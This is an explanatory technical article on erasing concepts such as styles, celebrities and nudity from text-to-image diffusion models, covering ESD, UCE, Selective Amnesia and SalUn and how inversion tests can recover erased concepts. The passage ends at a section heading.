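# Erasing a concept from a diffusion model by training on images of it

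## How text-to-image diffusion works and what erasing a concept means

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, artistic style, person or kind of unsafe content. Most of these generators are text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Their developers train them on huge collections of images from the web, which include copyrighted styles and pornography.

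Before erasure, developers had other ways to keep a model from producing unwanted images. They can filter the output, but anyone who has the code and weights of an open model can turn the filter off. They can also filter the training images and retrain the model from scratch. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and only partly worked. On 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector flagged 417 images from the retrained model, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Erasure instead edits the weights of the finished model, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

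### The denoiser

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later diffusion models follow. Training starts by spoiling images. Take a clean image $x_0$, draw an array of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, pick a step $t$ between 1 and $T$ (they used $T = 1000$), and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

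The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so $x_1$ looks like the image and $x_T$ is practically pure noise. A neural network with weights $\theta$ then receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. This network is the denoiser, written $\epsilon_\theta$, and training adjusts its weights to make the squared error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

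The strict probabilistic derivation weights each step differently. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights and got much better pictures. The FID score, a statistical distance between generated and real images, fell from 13.51 to 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

Running such a network on every pixel of a large picture takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduces this by first training an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller array, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. All the noising and denoising happens on latents. In SDXL, a larger relative of the original Stable Diffusion, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes four grids of 128 by 128 numbers. From here on, $x_0$ stands for the latent of a clean image and $x_t$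 for a noisy latent, and the equations stay the same.

### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, $c$. These enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, each of which computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(x_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c$$

where $\varphi(x_t)$ is the network's internal description of the noisy latent and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Each location in the image has a query. The layer compares that query with the key of every text vector and passes back a mix of the values, weighted by how well they match. Only $W_K$ and $W_V$ act on the text.

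The rest of the denoiser consists mostly of convolutions and self-attention layers, where image locations attend to each other. These layers don't receive the prompt directly, but they produce much of the image. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which was generated from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention contribution depended on whether the prompt contained the word, while self-attention contributed features of a car both times.

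Prompts alone steer these models rather weakly, and nearly every sampler strengthens them with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the label of a randomly chosen fraction of the images with a null input, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. In a text-to-image model the null input is the empty text, or null prompt. At generation time the sampler asks for both predictions and combines them:

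$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{null}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{null}})$$

The number $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $w=1$ only the prompted prediction counts. Above 1, as *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains, the formula exaggerates the difference between the two, which ties the picture more closely to the prompt and makes the results less varied. A usual setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. (Ho and Salimans wrote the formula differently, and their $w$ is one less than this one.)

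The subtraction makes sense because predicted noise is also a direction. Multiplied by a negative factor, it estimates the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images, which is the direction that makes $x_t$ more probable. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets predicted noise this way, with $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ representing the gradient among images that fit the prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{null}}$ the gradient among images in general.

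The image prior is what the denoiser predicts without a prompt, which in practice means $\epsilon_{\text{null}}$. In a perfect model, the prior would be consistent with the prompted predictions. The distribution of all images is an average over the distributions for each caption, so if the prompt "church" produces churches, the prior must include churches too. But the network learns the two predictions from separate training examples, and nothing in its architecture enforces this consistency. Fine-tuning can therefore change $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ for one prompt and leave $\epsilon_{\text{null}}$ nearly unchanged. When the sampler runs on the null prompt, the bracket in the guidance formula is zero, so $w$ has no effect and sampling uses only the image prior.

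### Running the sampler forwards and backwards

Generation begins with a random noise array, the seed latent $x_T$, and removes noise step by step. The sampler of Ho and colleagues stirred in a little fresh noise each time. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained denoiser works without it. Their sampler, DDIM, first estimates the clean latent and then moves to the next lower noise level:

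$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

DDIM can skip most of the steps, which made it 10 to 50 times faster in the DDIM paper's experiments. It is also deterministic, so a given seed latent and prompt always produce the same picture.

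One can therefore try to walk the path in reverse. DDIM inversion starts from an image and looks for a seed latent that regenerates it. Write $r_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ for the ratio of noise to image at step $t$. Solving the sampling step for $x_t$ then gives

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\left(\frac{x_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}} + (r_t - r_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right)$$

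This is exact but circular, since the denoiser on the right needs the very latent that the equation is meant to deliver. Standard inversion gets out of the circle with an approximation. It uses the noise predicted at the latent it already has:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) \approx \epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1},t,c)$$

(Some versions, including the one in *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also use $t-1$ as the step number.) If the steps are small, neighbouring latents are nearly alike, so substituting one for the other should do little harm. That holds for most of the path, but *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) reports large errors in the first inversion steps, close to the clean image, even with 1,000 steps.

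These errors leave a visible pattern in the inverted latents. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) compared inverted latents with the true noise from which the same pictures were generated. It found that neighbouring values in the inverted latents were correlated, whereas true noise has no structure. In SDXL, the strongest correlations within small patches averaged 0.036 for true noise, 0.155 for inverted latents and 0.637 for the generated images. Errors were worst in smooth areas such as sky, where most of the error arose in the first tenth of the inversion. In some latents, the coarse shape of the object was still recognisable. Any test that starts from an inverted latent of a church therefore starts with traces of that church.

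Guidance amplifies the error, so *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) follows the common practice of inverting at $w=1$ and generating at $w=7.5$. Corrected forms of inversion solve the exact equation numerically. Zeng and colleagues found that existing methods could reproduce the image reasonably well from a latent that was still some distance from the true one, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the inversion found the original seed.

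### Erasing a concept by its name

Text-keyed erasure defines the concept by its prompt and uses no dataset of images. ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. It starts from a wish about probabilities: take the original model's distribution over images, and divide the probability of each image by the probability that it shows the concept $c$, raised to a power $\eta$:

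$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the weights of the original model. Taking gradients of logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and because predicted noise stands for such a gradient, the wish becomes a training target for the edited model's prediction under the concept's name:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon^*_{\text{null}} - \eta\,(\epsilon^*_{c} - \epsilon^*_{\text{null}})$$

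This is the guidance formula with a negative scale, $w=-\eta$. At each of 1,000 updates, the model being edited is prompted with the name and produces a partly denoised latent. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the name and once with the null prompt, and training moves the edited model's prediction towards the combination above. ESD therefore does use images in a sense, but the model generates them itself, and the user specifies the concept to erase with only a word or short phrase.

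Ordinary guidance multiplies the effect of the edit during sampling. If $\eta=1$, training has reached its target, and the null prediction hasn't changed, then the edited model at a guidance scale of 7.5 samples as the original would at $-7.5$.

The choice of layers matters as much as the loss. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for styles. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and mostly leaves other painters' styles intact. ESD-u trains the other layers and is meant for targets such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention them. It reduced the number of flagged images from 796 to 134. In tests on ten object classes, the average share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but recognition of the remaining classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches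 remained the most recognisable after erasure, at 54.2%, with the crosses gone but the buildings still there.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training altogether. Their method, UCE, computes new matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ for the cross-attention layers and touches nothing else. Given a list $E$ of concepts to edit, a substitute $c_i^*$ for each, and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve, it looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

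$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

The first sum makes the erased name produce the substitute's keys or values, and the second keeps the preserved names' keys or values close to what they were. For an artist the substitute might be "art"; for nudity it is the null prompt. Because the problem is a form of least squares, it has an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute. It can erase about 100 artists at once before the images start to match their prompts less well. *Empty SPACE* (2026) adds a third term to UCE's objective, which guarantees that the solution exists and helps preserve other concepts.

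### What stays in place under the null prompt

The exact solution also shows how much the edit does when the prompt is empty. Write $c_\varnothing$ for a text vector of the null prompt and $M$ for the sum of $cc^\top$ over both lists. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives

$$(W - W^{\text{old}})\,c_\varnothing = \sum_{c_i\in E}\left(W^{\text{old}}c_i^* - W^{\text{old}}c_i\right)\left(c_i^\top M^{-1} c_\varnothing\right)$$

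The first bracket is the intended shift for concept $i$. The second is a single number that measures the overlap between the concept's text vector and that of the null prompt, adjusted for everything else on the lists. If the overlap is small, the keys and values of the null prompt hardly change, and neither does the image prior. Putting the null prompt on the preserve list would hold them in place. In either case, the edit doesn't change the convolutions and self-attention layers, which helped to draw a car without the word "car".

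No such formula exists for ESD-x, but the reasoning is similar. Its loss includes the edited model's prediction for the concept's name but not for the null prompt, so the prior changes only as a side effect of shared weights. ESD-u has the same loss, but it changes layers that operate regardless of the prompt, so the side effect could well be larger.

Finding this out requires a test that doesn't use the concept's name. The usual measure is the recovery rate, the share of test outputs in which a classifier or detector finds the erased concept (papers also call it attack success rate or concept reproduction rate). A white-box test uses the erased model's weights to prepare the input. A black-box test prepares the input on another model, often the unedited original, then gives it to the erased model.

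Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, ran both kinds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten object classes. They generated pictures of each class with the original model, inverted them into seed latents, and had the erased model generate images from those latents in 50 steps. Besides ESD and UCE, they tested Receler, which trains its erasure against adversarial prompts. The table gives recovery rates for prompts that name the object and for inverted latents with the null prompt. The original model scored 96.1% on prompts that name the object.

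| Method | Named in the prompt | Inverted latent, black-box | Inverted latent, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 57.3% | 92.9% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 95.2% | 94.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 79.0% | 94.4% |

The black-box column is more informative. There, the original model made the seed latents, so the erased model reproduces the picture only if its null prediction still follows much the same path. UCE reproduces it almost every time, as the algebra suggests it should. ESD loses the object in over two-fifths of cases, presumably because its fine-tuning disturbs the prior more. The white-box figures are much higher for ESD and Receler and about the same for UCE, but they are harder to interpret. The same edited network performs both inversion and generation, so it can largely undo during generation whatever it did to the image during inversion, and the picture may return even if the network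 has only a weak prior for it.

### Training on images instead

Selective Amnesia, SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands are image-trained erasure methods, which define the concept with images. Their objectives use a forget set of images of the concept and, in most cases, a retain set of images that help preserve everything else. Selective Amnesia, for example, trains the model to produce other images when a prompt names the concept. If text-keyed methods such as ESD and UCE are weak because they work on the word, a loss computed on images might reach the image prior.

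The question is whether a concept erased by training on images stays erased when the input is an image or a seed latent. Such training may remove the concept itself, which Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call destruction-based removal in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. Or it may cut only the link from the concept's name, leaving the model able to draw the concept by other routes. This is close to what Lu, Kriplani and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance, and to what Xiang and colleagues conclude from tests of twelve erasure methods. Inversion tests may be unable to distinguish these cases, because Xiang and colleagues also found that an optimised inversion with no further constraint can produce a picture of the concept from a randomly initialised network that has learned nothing about images.

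## Selective Amnesia: giving the concept's name other images

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. Continual learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to prevent this. *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) uses its methods to make a trained generator forget one concept and keep the rest. The method applies to conditional models that learn by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood of their training images, including text-to-image diffusion models. It doesn't require the original training data, because the model generates the images it needs.

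### Bayes' rule with the sign reversed

Divide the training data into $D_f$, the captioned images of the concept, and $D_r$, everything else. Bayes' rule relates what the whole dataset implies about the weights $\theta$ to what $D_r$ alone implies:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_f,D_r) = \log p(D_f\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D_r) + C$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the weights. In continual learning, a network has already learned $D_r$ when $D_f$ arrives, so the likelihood of the new data gets added to what the network knew before. Heng and Soh begin with a model that has learned both, and they want the weights that $D_r$ alone would favour. They therefore move one term to the other side:

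$$\log p(\theta\mid D_r) = -\log p(D_f\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D_f,D_r) + C$$

Good weights now make the concept's images unlikely but remain plausible given the dataset as a whole.

The last term has no usable formula. But the original weights $\theta^*$ lie at a peak of that distribution, and a technique called elastic weight consolidation (EWC) replaces the peak with a bell curve centred on them:

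$$\log p(\theta\mid D_f,D_r) \approx -\lambda\sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, the average squared derivative of the training objective with respect to that weight. The penalty for changing a weight grows with $F_i$, so weights with $F_i$ near zero can change almost freely. The coefficient $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty. A full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to store for a large network, so Heng and Soh keep only the diagonal.

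The penalty wasn't enough to protect the rest of the model. In preliminary experiments, the model gradually became worse at generating the images it was supposed to keep. Heng and Soh therefore added generative replay: before the forgetting starts, the model generates a retain set from other prompts, and it then keeps training on those images. To fit this into the derivation, they add $\log p(D_r\mid\theta)$ to both sides of the reversed equation. By Bayes' rule the left side becomes $2\log p(\theta\mid D_r) - \log p(\theta)$ plus a constant. They also assume a uniform prior, which makes $\log p(\theta)$ constant, and get

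$$\log p(\theta\mid D_r) = \frac12\Big[-\log p(D_f\mid\theta) - \lambda\sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 + \log p(D_r\mid\theta)\Big] + C$$

### Why lowering a lower bound fails

The first term in the brackets is a problem because these models can't compute the likelihood of an image. They train instead on the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never larger than the log-likelihood. For a diffusion model, the ELBO is the negative of the squared error in the predicted noise, up to weighting and a constant. Maximising the ELBO pushes the likelihood up from below, but minimising it need not lower the likelihood, since the bound can fall while the likelihood stays the same.

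Heng and Soh had this problem with a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder turns each image into a short vector and a decoder turns vectors back into images. They minimised the ELBO for the digit zero, with replay for the other digits. The model still generated zeros, and its other digits became much worse. A likely reason is that the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood depends on how well the encoder matches the decoder. Training can lower the ELBO by making the encoder worse, and the encoder isn't used to generate new digits.

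A second problem affects diffusion models in particular. Squared error has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing it forever. Panda, M S and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, start from much the same Bayesian identity and do push the bound down, with a quadratic penalty to limit how far the weights move. When they erased the digit one from a diffusion model, a single pass through the forget set removed 75% of the ones and left an FID of 14. After five passes all the ones were gone, but the FID had risen to 219. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization*, removed 50 individual training images, one after another, by increasing the model's error on each. The likelihood of those images fell sharply, but the FID of the model's output exceeded 430 on both datasets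 they tried.

Heng and Soh avoid both problems by never lowering anything. They choose surrogate images, a distribution $q(x\mid c_f)$ of substitutes for the concept, and maximise the likelihood of those images under the concept's prompt $c_f$. For a diffusion model, this amounts to minimising

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim q(x\mid c_f)}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_f)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c_r)\sim D_r}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_r)\|^2$$

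where $D_r$ now stands for the generated retain set. With uniform random pixels as the surrogate for zero, the autoencoder stopped drawing zeros and kept the other digits.

The first term is the ordinary training loss with deliberately wrong captions. To erase airplanes, Selective Amnesia trains the model on pictures of something else labelled "airplane". The derivation began with images of the concept, but the forgetting term no longer contains any. The training images therefore show only what should replace the concept, and the concept itself is defined only by the prompt. No term directly changes what the denoiser predicts for a noisy image of an airplane with a different prompt or no prompt. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) brought erased concepts back by using a learned word embedding in place of the name.

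### What the theorem guarantees

Heng and Soh prove that training on surrogates does lower the likelihood they originally wanted to lower. Write $p(x\mid c_f)$ for the true distribution of the concept's images, and $\theta^q$ for the weights that maximise the likelihood of the surrogates under the concept's prompt. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the original model has learned the training distribution perfectly, and that the surrogates have a different distribution from the concept's images. Then

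$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid c_f)}\big[\log p(x\mid\theta^q,c_f)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid c_f)}\big[\log p(x\mid\theta^*,c_f)\big]$$

In words, given the concept's name, real images of the concept are on average no more likely under the new model than under the old one. Corollary 1 gives the size of the drop if the new model also learns the surrogates perfectly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid c_f)}\big[\log p(x\mid\theta^q,c_f)-\log p(x\mid\theta^*,c_f)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x\mid c_f)\,\|\,q(x\mid c_f)\big)$$

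The right-hand side is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The more the surrogates differ from the concept, the less likely the concept's images become.

The theorem is weaker than it may look, because any other weights would also satisfy its inequality, whether or not they came from training on surrogates. The original model is assumed to match the data's distribution exactly, and no model can give the data a higher average log-likelihood than that distribution does. The corollary is more informative, but it describes the optimum of the first term alone, and the penalty and replay also affect where training ends up.

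A lower average likelihood also doesn't mean that the concept is gone. If a model responds to "airplane" with an airplane half the time and with noise otherwise, the average log-likelihood of airplane images has fallen by only about $\log 2$, but that is enough to satisfy the theorem. Both results concern the likelihood of images given the name $c_f$, not the likelihood the model assigns to the same images without it.

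### Noise in place of airplanes

In their first test of diffusion models, Heng and Soh used CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes, and a model that took a class label instead of a text prompt. They trained the model to produce uniform noise for the label "airplane", using 5,000 images from the original model both to estimate the Fisher information and for replay. They then ran a separate classifier on the images generated for that label.

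The average probability that the classifier assigned to "airplane" fell from 0.979 to 0.156 at $\lambda=10$. Equal probabilities for all ten classes would be 0.1 each. The other nine classes kept their quality, with an FID of 9.08 compared with 9.67 for the original model. Heng and Soh don't consider the lower FID a true improvement, because the images became slightly more faithful but less varied, which suggests mild overfitting to the replayed images.

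Without replay, the FID rose to 126 and the airplane probability was still 0.737, so the method failed at both tasks. Panda and colleagues also tried Selective Amnesia without images to retain, on models that take no class label, and got mostly poor results. On CIFAR-10, it removed only 2% of automobiles. It removed 85% of ships, but the FID reached 250. They allowed every method only a few passes through the data, which may have disadvantaged Selective Amnesia.

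The Fisher penalty also matters. At $\lambda=1$ the FID was 19.3 and the airplane probability was 0.700. Forgetting was less successful with this weaker penalty, which is odd because the weights had more freedom to move. Heng and Soh found the images at $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=10$ hard to tell apart by eye, so part of the difference may come from the classifier, which was trained on photographs and can't classify noise meaningfully.

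### Celebrities

With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the surrogates can be realistic pictures. To erase Brad Pitt, Heng and Soh generated 1,000 images from the prompt "a middle aged man" and trained the model to produce such images when a prompt contained his name. For Angelina Jolie, they used "a middle aged woman". In another version, both names produced clowns. The retain set was 5,000 images generated from random prompts written by a language model.

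They compared the version with ordinary people against ESD-x and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which leaves the weights unchanged and steers sampling away from an unwanted concept. For each celebrity, they generated 20 images from each of 50 prompts and ran a celebrity detector on them. The scores below are the average probability that a detected face belongs to the celebrity.

| Model | Pitt: score | Pitt: images without a face | Jolie: score | Jolie: images without a face |
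|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.606 | 10.4% | 0.738 | 11.7% |
| SLD | 0.005 | 14.1% | 0.033 | 11.9% |
| ESD-x | 0.020 | 34.7% | 0.034 | 32.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.075 | 5.8% | 0.077 | 4.4% |

Selective Amnesia was the most reliable at producing images with people in them, but its faces resembled the celebrities more often than those of the other two methods. Heng and Soh suspect that SLD scored so low because it distorts faces. The faceless images from ESD-x can't explain its lower score, because they aren't counted in it. Most faces scored close to zero and a few scored very high, which the averages don't show. Heng and Soh thought that at most one of the five highest-scoring images for Pitt could pass for him.

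Erasure sometimes affected prompts that didn't contain the erased name. After erasing Jolie, Heng and Soh asked the model for a realistic picture from the film *Maleficent*, in which she plays the title role, and it drew the surrogate woman or a clown in costume. This is one of the few hints that the method can erase a person whom the prompt doesn't name, but it is anecdotal, and the model may simply have linked the name "Maleficent" with Jolie's. Heng and Soh had trained all layers of the denoiser, and they observed that training only the cross-attention layers made the erasure less likely to carry over to such prompts.

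Training every layer to erase Jolie also slightly changed pictures of Jennifer Aniston, while pictures of Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan looked much the same as before. Heng and Soh call this concept leakage and attribute it to Aniston's greater similarity to Jolie. It disappeared when they trained only the cross-attention layers, so the user has to choose between protecting similar people and erasing someone from prompts that don't mention the name.

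### Nudity

Many prompts can lead to nudity without naming it, for example by mentioning an artist who painted nudes. Heng and Soh therefore followed ESD-u and trained only the layers outside cross-attention, which operate regardless of the prompt. During training, they paired the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" with images generated from the prompt "a person wearing clothes".

They ran two tests. In one, they used the 4,703 prompts on which Gandikota and colleagues had tested ESD, few of which explicitly mention nudity. In the other, they generated 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a naked person". The table shows the total number of exposed body parts that a nudity detector found. The totals are rough because they include feet and armpits and the detector makes mistakes.

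| Model | Mostly indirect prompts | Explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 809 | 3,845 |
| SLD | 204 | 1,363 |
| ESD-u | 133 | 254 |
| Selective Amnesia | 292 | 768 |

Selective Amnesia removed 80% of the detections for the explicit prompt but only 64% for the others. SLD had the opposite pattern, and ESD-u did best on both tests. Heng and Soh inspected the images that still contained nudity in the first test and found that the prompts generally named artistic styles or figures associated with nudity, not nudity itself.

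They suggest that SLD and ESD have an advantage because both use Stable Diffusion's guidance mechanism. Each subtracts the noise prediction associated with nudity, which gives the model a direction to move away from. Selective Amnesia provides only a new target for four words. Its learned change worked best on prompts close to those training words, even in layers that operate for every prompt.

### Costs and later work

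Heng and Soh acknowledge this weakness on what they call global concepts. They also note that someone has to choose the surrogate by hand. Later evaluators chose rather coarse surrogates. For example, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) used "painting" for artistic styles and "animated character" for copyrighted characters.

The Fisher estimate also takes a lot of compute, because the ELBO of a diffusion model sums over all noise levels for every sample. Erasing one celebrity took about 20 hours on four GPUs, although preliminary runs got similar results in six hours on two.

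The diagonal may also be a poor estimate of the full Fisher matrix. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, compared the two in a diffusion model small enough for the full matrix to fit in memory. The relative error was close to 1 at every noise level they checked, about as bad as replacing the whole matrix with zeros. At high noise levels, the gradients from different images pointed in nearly the same direction, so a matrix built from their average gave a much better approximation for the same amount of computation. Combined with replay, the improved penalty more than halved forgetting when a model learned the classes of ImageNet in sequence. Wang and colleagues didn't test it on erasure. In Heng and Soh's experiments even the diagonal version helped, perhaps because any penalty on changing the weights helps somewhat.

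Research on erasing many concepts in sequence supports that guess. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, credit Selective Amnesia as the first to treat concept forgetting as a continual-learning problem. Several newer methods have a similar three-part loss. The loss in *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (2025) uses retain images from a public dataset and keeps the weights close to those from the previous erasure. George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, penalise changes to all parameters equally instead of weighting them by Fisher information. After ten erasures, their model could still draw 74% of closely related concepts, compared with 61% without the penalty and 39% without replay.

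George and colleagues also choose their substitutes differently. Corollary 1 implies that substitutes far from the concept are better, but these require a large change in the denoiser, which harms neighbouring concepts. So for each prompt that names the concept, they pick the substitute that changes the predicted noise least, such as a peach on a board for an apple on a board. They select the concepts for replay by the same measure. With fixed substitutes and without this selection of replay concepts, only 41% of related concepts survived ten erasures.

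Using one substitute for many concepts also causes problems. Wu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities in sequence by directly editing the cross-attention weights to redirect each name to "person". The edits interfered with one another, partly because they all used the same substitute. When Wu and colleagues prevented later edits from changing how the model represented "person", the FID on unrelated prompts fell from 107 to 49.

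In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) examined how such training changes the weights in Concept Ablation, another method that redirects a concept to a substitute. They found that the changes depended mainly on the substitute, and that different concepts with the same substitute produced highly correlated changes. They conclude that in this kind of unlearning, the model relearns the substitute and attaches it to the old name. The forgetting term in Selective Amnesia has the same structure, since it trains the model to draw the substitute well without measuring its performance on the concept's own images.

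## SalUn and Scissorhands: choosing which weights to change

Selective Amnesia lets every weight move but penalises changes to the important ones. SalUn and Scissorhands instead first find the weights that matter most for the concept's images. Both do this with gradients on the forget set, so they again use pictures of the concept, which Selective Amnesia's forgetting term left out. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) selects half of the weights and trains only those. *Scissorhands* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) overwrites a smaller share of the weights with random numbers and then repairs the whole network.

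Both methods come from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Researchers usually compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without that data. Fan and colleagues first tested several unlearning methods built for image classifiers on a small diffusion model that draws the ten classes of CIFAR-10, trying to make it forget airplanes. Raising the model's error on airplanes, or pairing them with wrong labels, also degraded its images of the other classes. Fine-tuning on the other nine classes did not make it forget airplanes. Fan and colleagues suspected that these methods changed the wrong weights. If a network is partly modular, changing only the right part might remove one class without harming the rest.

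### SalUn's mask and loss

SalUn starts with the ordinary training loss, computed on images of the concept with their own prompt $c$ and written $\ell_f(\theta)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to a weight shows how strongly a small change in that weight affects the model's error on the concept. Its absolute value is the weight's saliency. SalUn computes it once, at the original weights $\theta^*$, and turns it into a mask of ones and zeros:

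$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \left|\partial \ell_f/\partial\theta_i\right|_{\theta=\theta^*} \ge \gamma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Only weights with $m_i=1$ change during training. The threshold $\gamma$ is normally the median, so half of the weights stay fixed, which Fan and colleagues call a sparsity of 50%.

The mask doesn't determine how the selected weights change. That depends on a separate loss:

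$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\sim D_f,\,\epsilon,\,t}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c')-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c_r)\sim D_r,\,\epsilon,\,t}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_r)\|^2$$

The first term takes a noisy image of the concept and compares the noise predicted under its own prompt $c$ with the noise predicted under a different prompt $c'$. Training reduces the difference. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, with weight $\beta$. (In their text, Fan and colleagues describe pairing the concept's prompt with an image of something else, as Selective Amnesia does. Their formula keeps the image of the concept and changes the prompt.)

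For nudity, they used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate a forget set of 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person" and a retain set of 800 images from "a photo of a person wearing clothes". The second prompt also served as $c'$. For objects, they used Imagenette, a dataset of photographs in ten easily recognised classes, with prompts of the form "an image of [class name]". The forget set for each class was presumably the dataset's own photographs of it.

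### What the loss requires

The forgetting term only penalizes the difference between two predictions and doesn't require the model to get worse at denoising images of the concept. In the nudity experiment, the retain images keep the prompt about clothes tied to pictures of clothed people, so the easiest way to make the predictions match is to change the one for the prompt about nudity.

An edit to the text pathway alone could achieve this. If the cross-attention layers produced the same keys and values for both prompts, as they would after a perfect UCE edit, the two predictions would be identical for every noisy image and the forgetting term would be zero. Yet the model's predictions under the null prompt could be unchanged. The loss compares the two predictions on images from the forget set, but it can reach its minimum while the image prior still contains the concept.

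The effect of the forgetting term also depends on the amount of noise. When $x_t$ is almost pure noise, the prompt strongly influences what the picture becomes, so matching the prediction for "wearing clothes" steers the sampler towards a clothed person. When $x_t$ contains little noise, the naked body is still visible, and a good denoiser should predict nearly the same noise for either prompt. The forgetting term is therefore already small at low noise levels and does little to change the model's predictions there.

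The image prior could still change as a side effect, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the edit that affects only the text, and the mask can allow weights in any layer to change.

### SalUn's results

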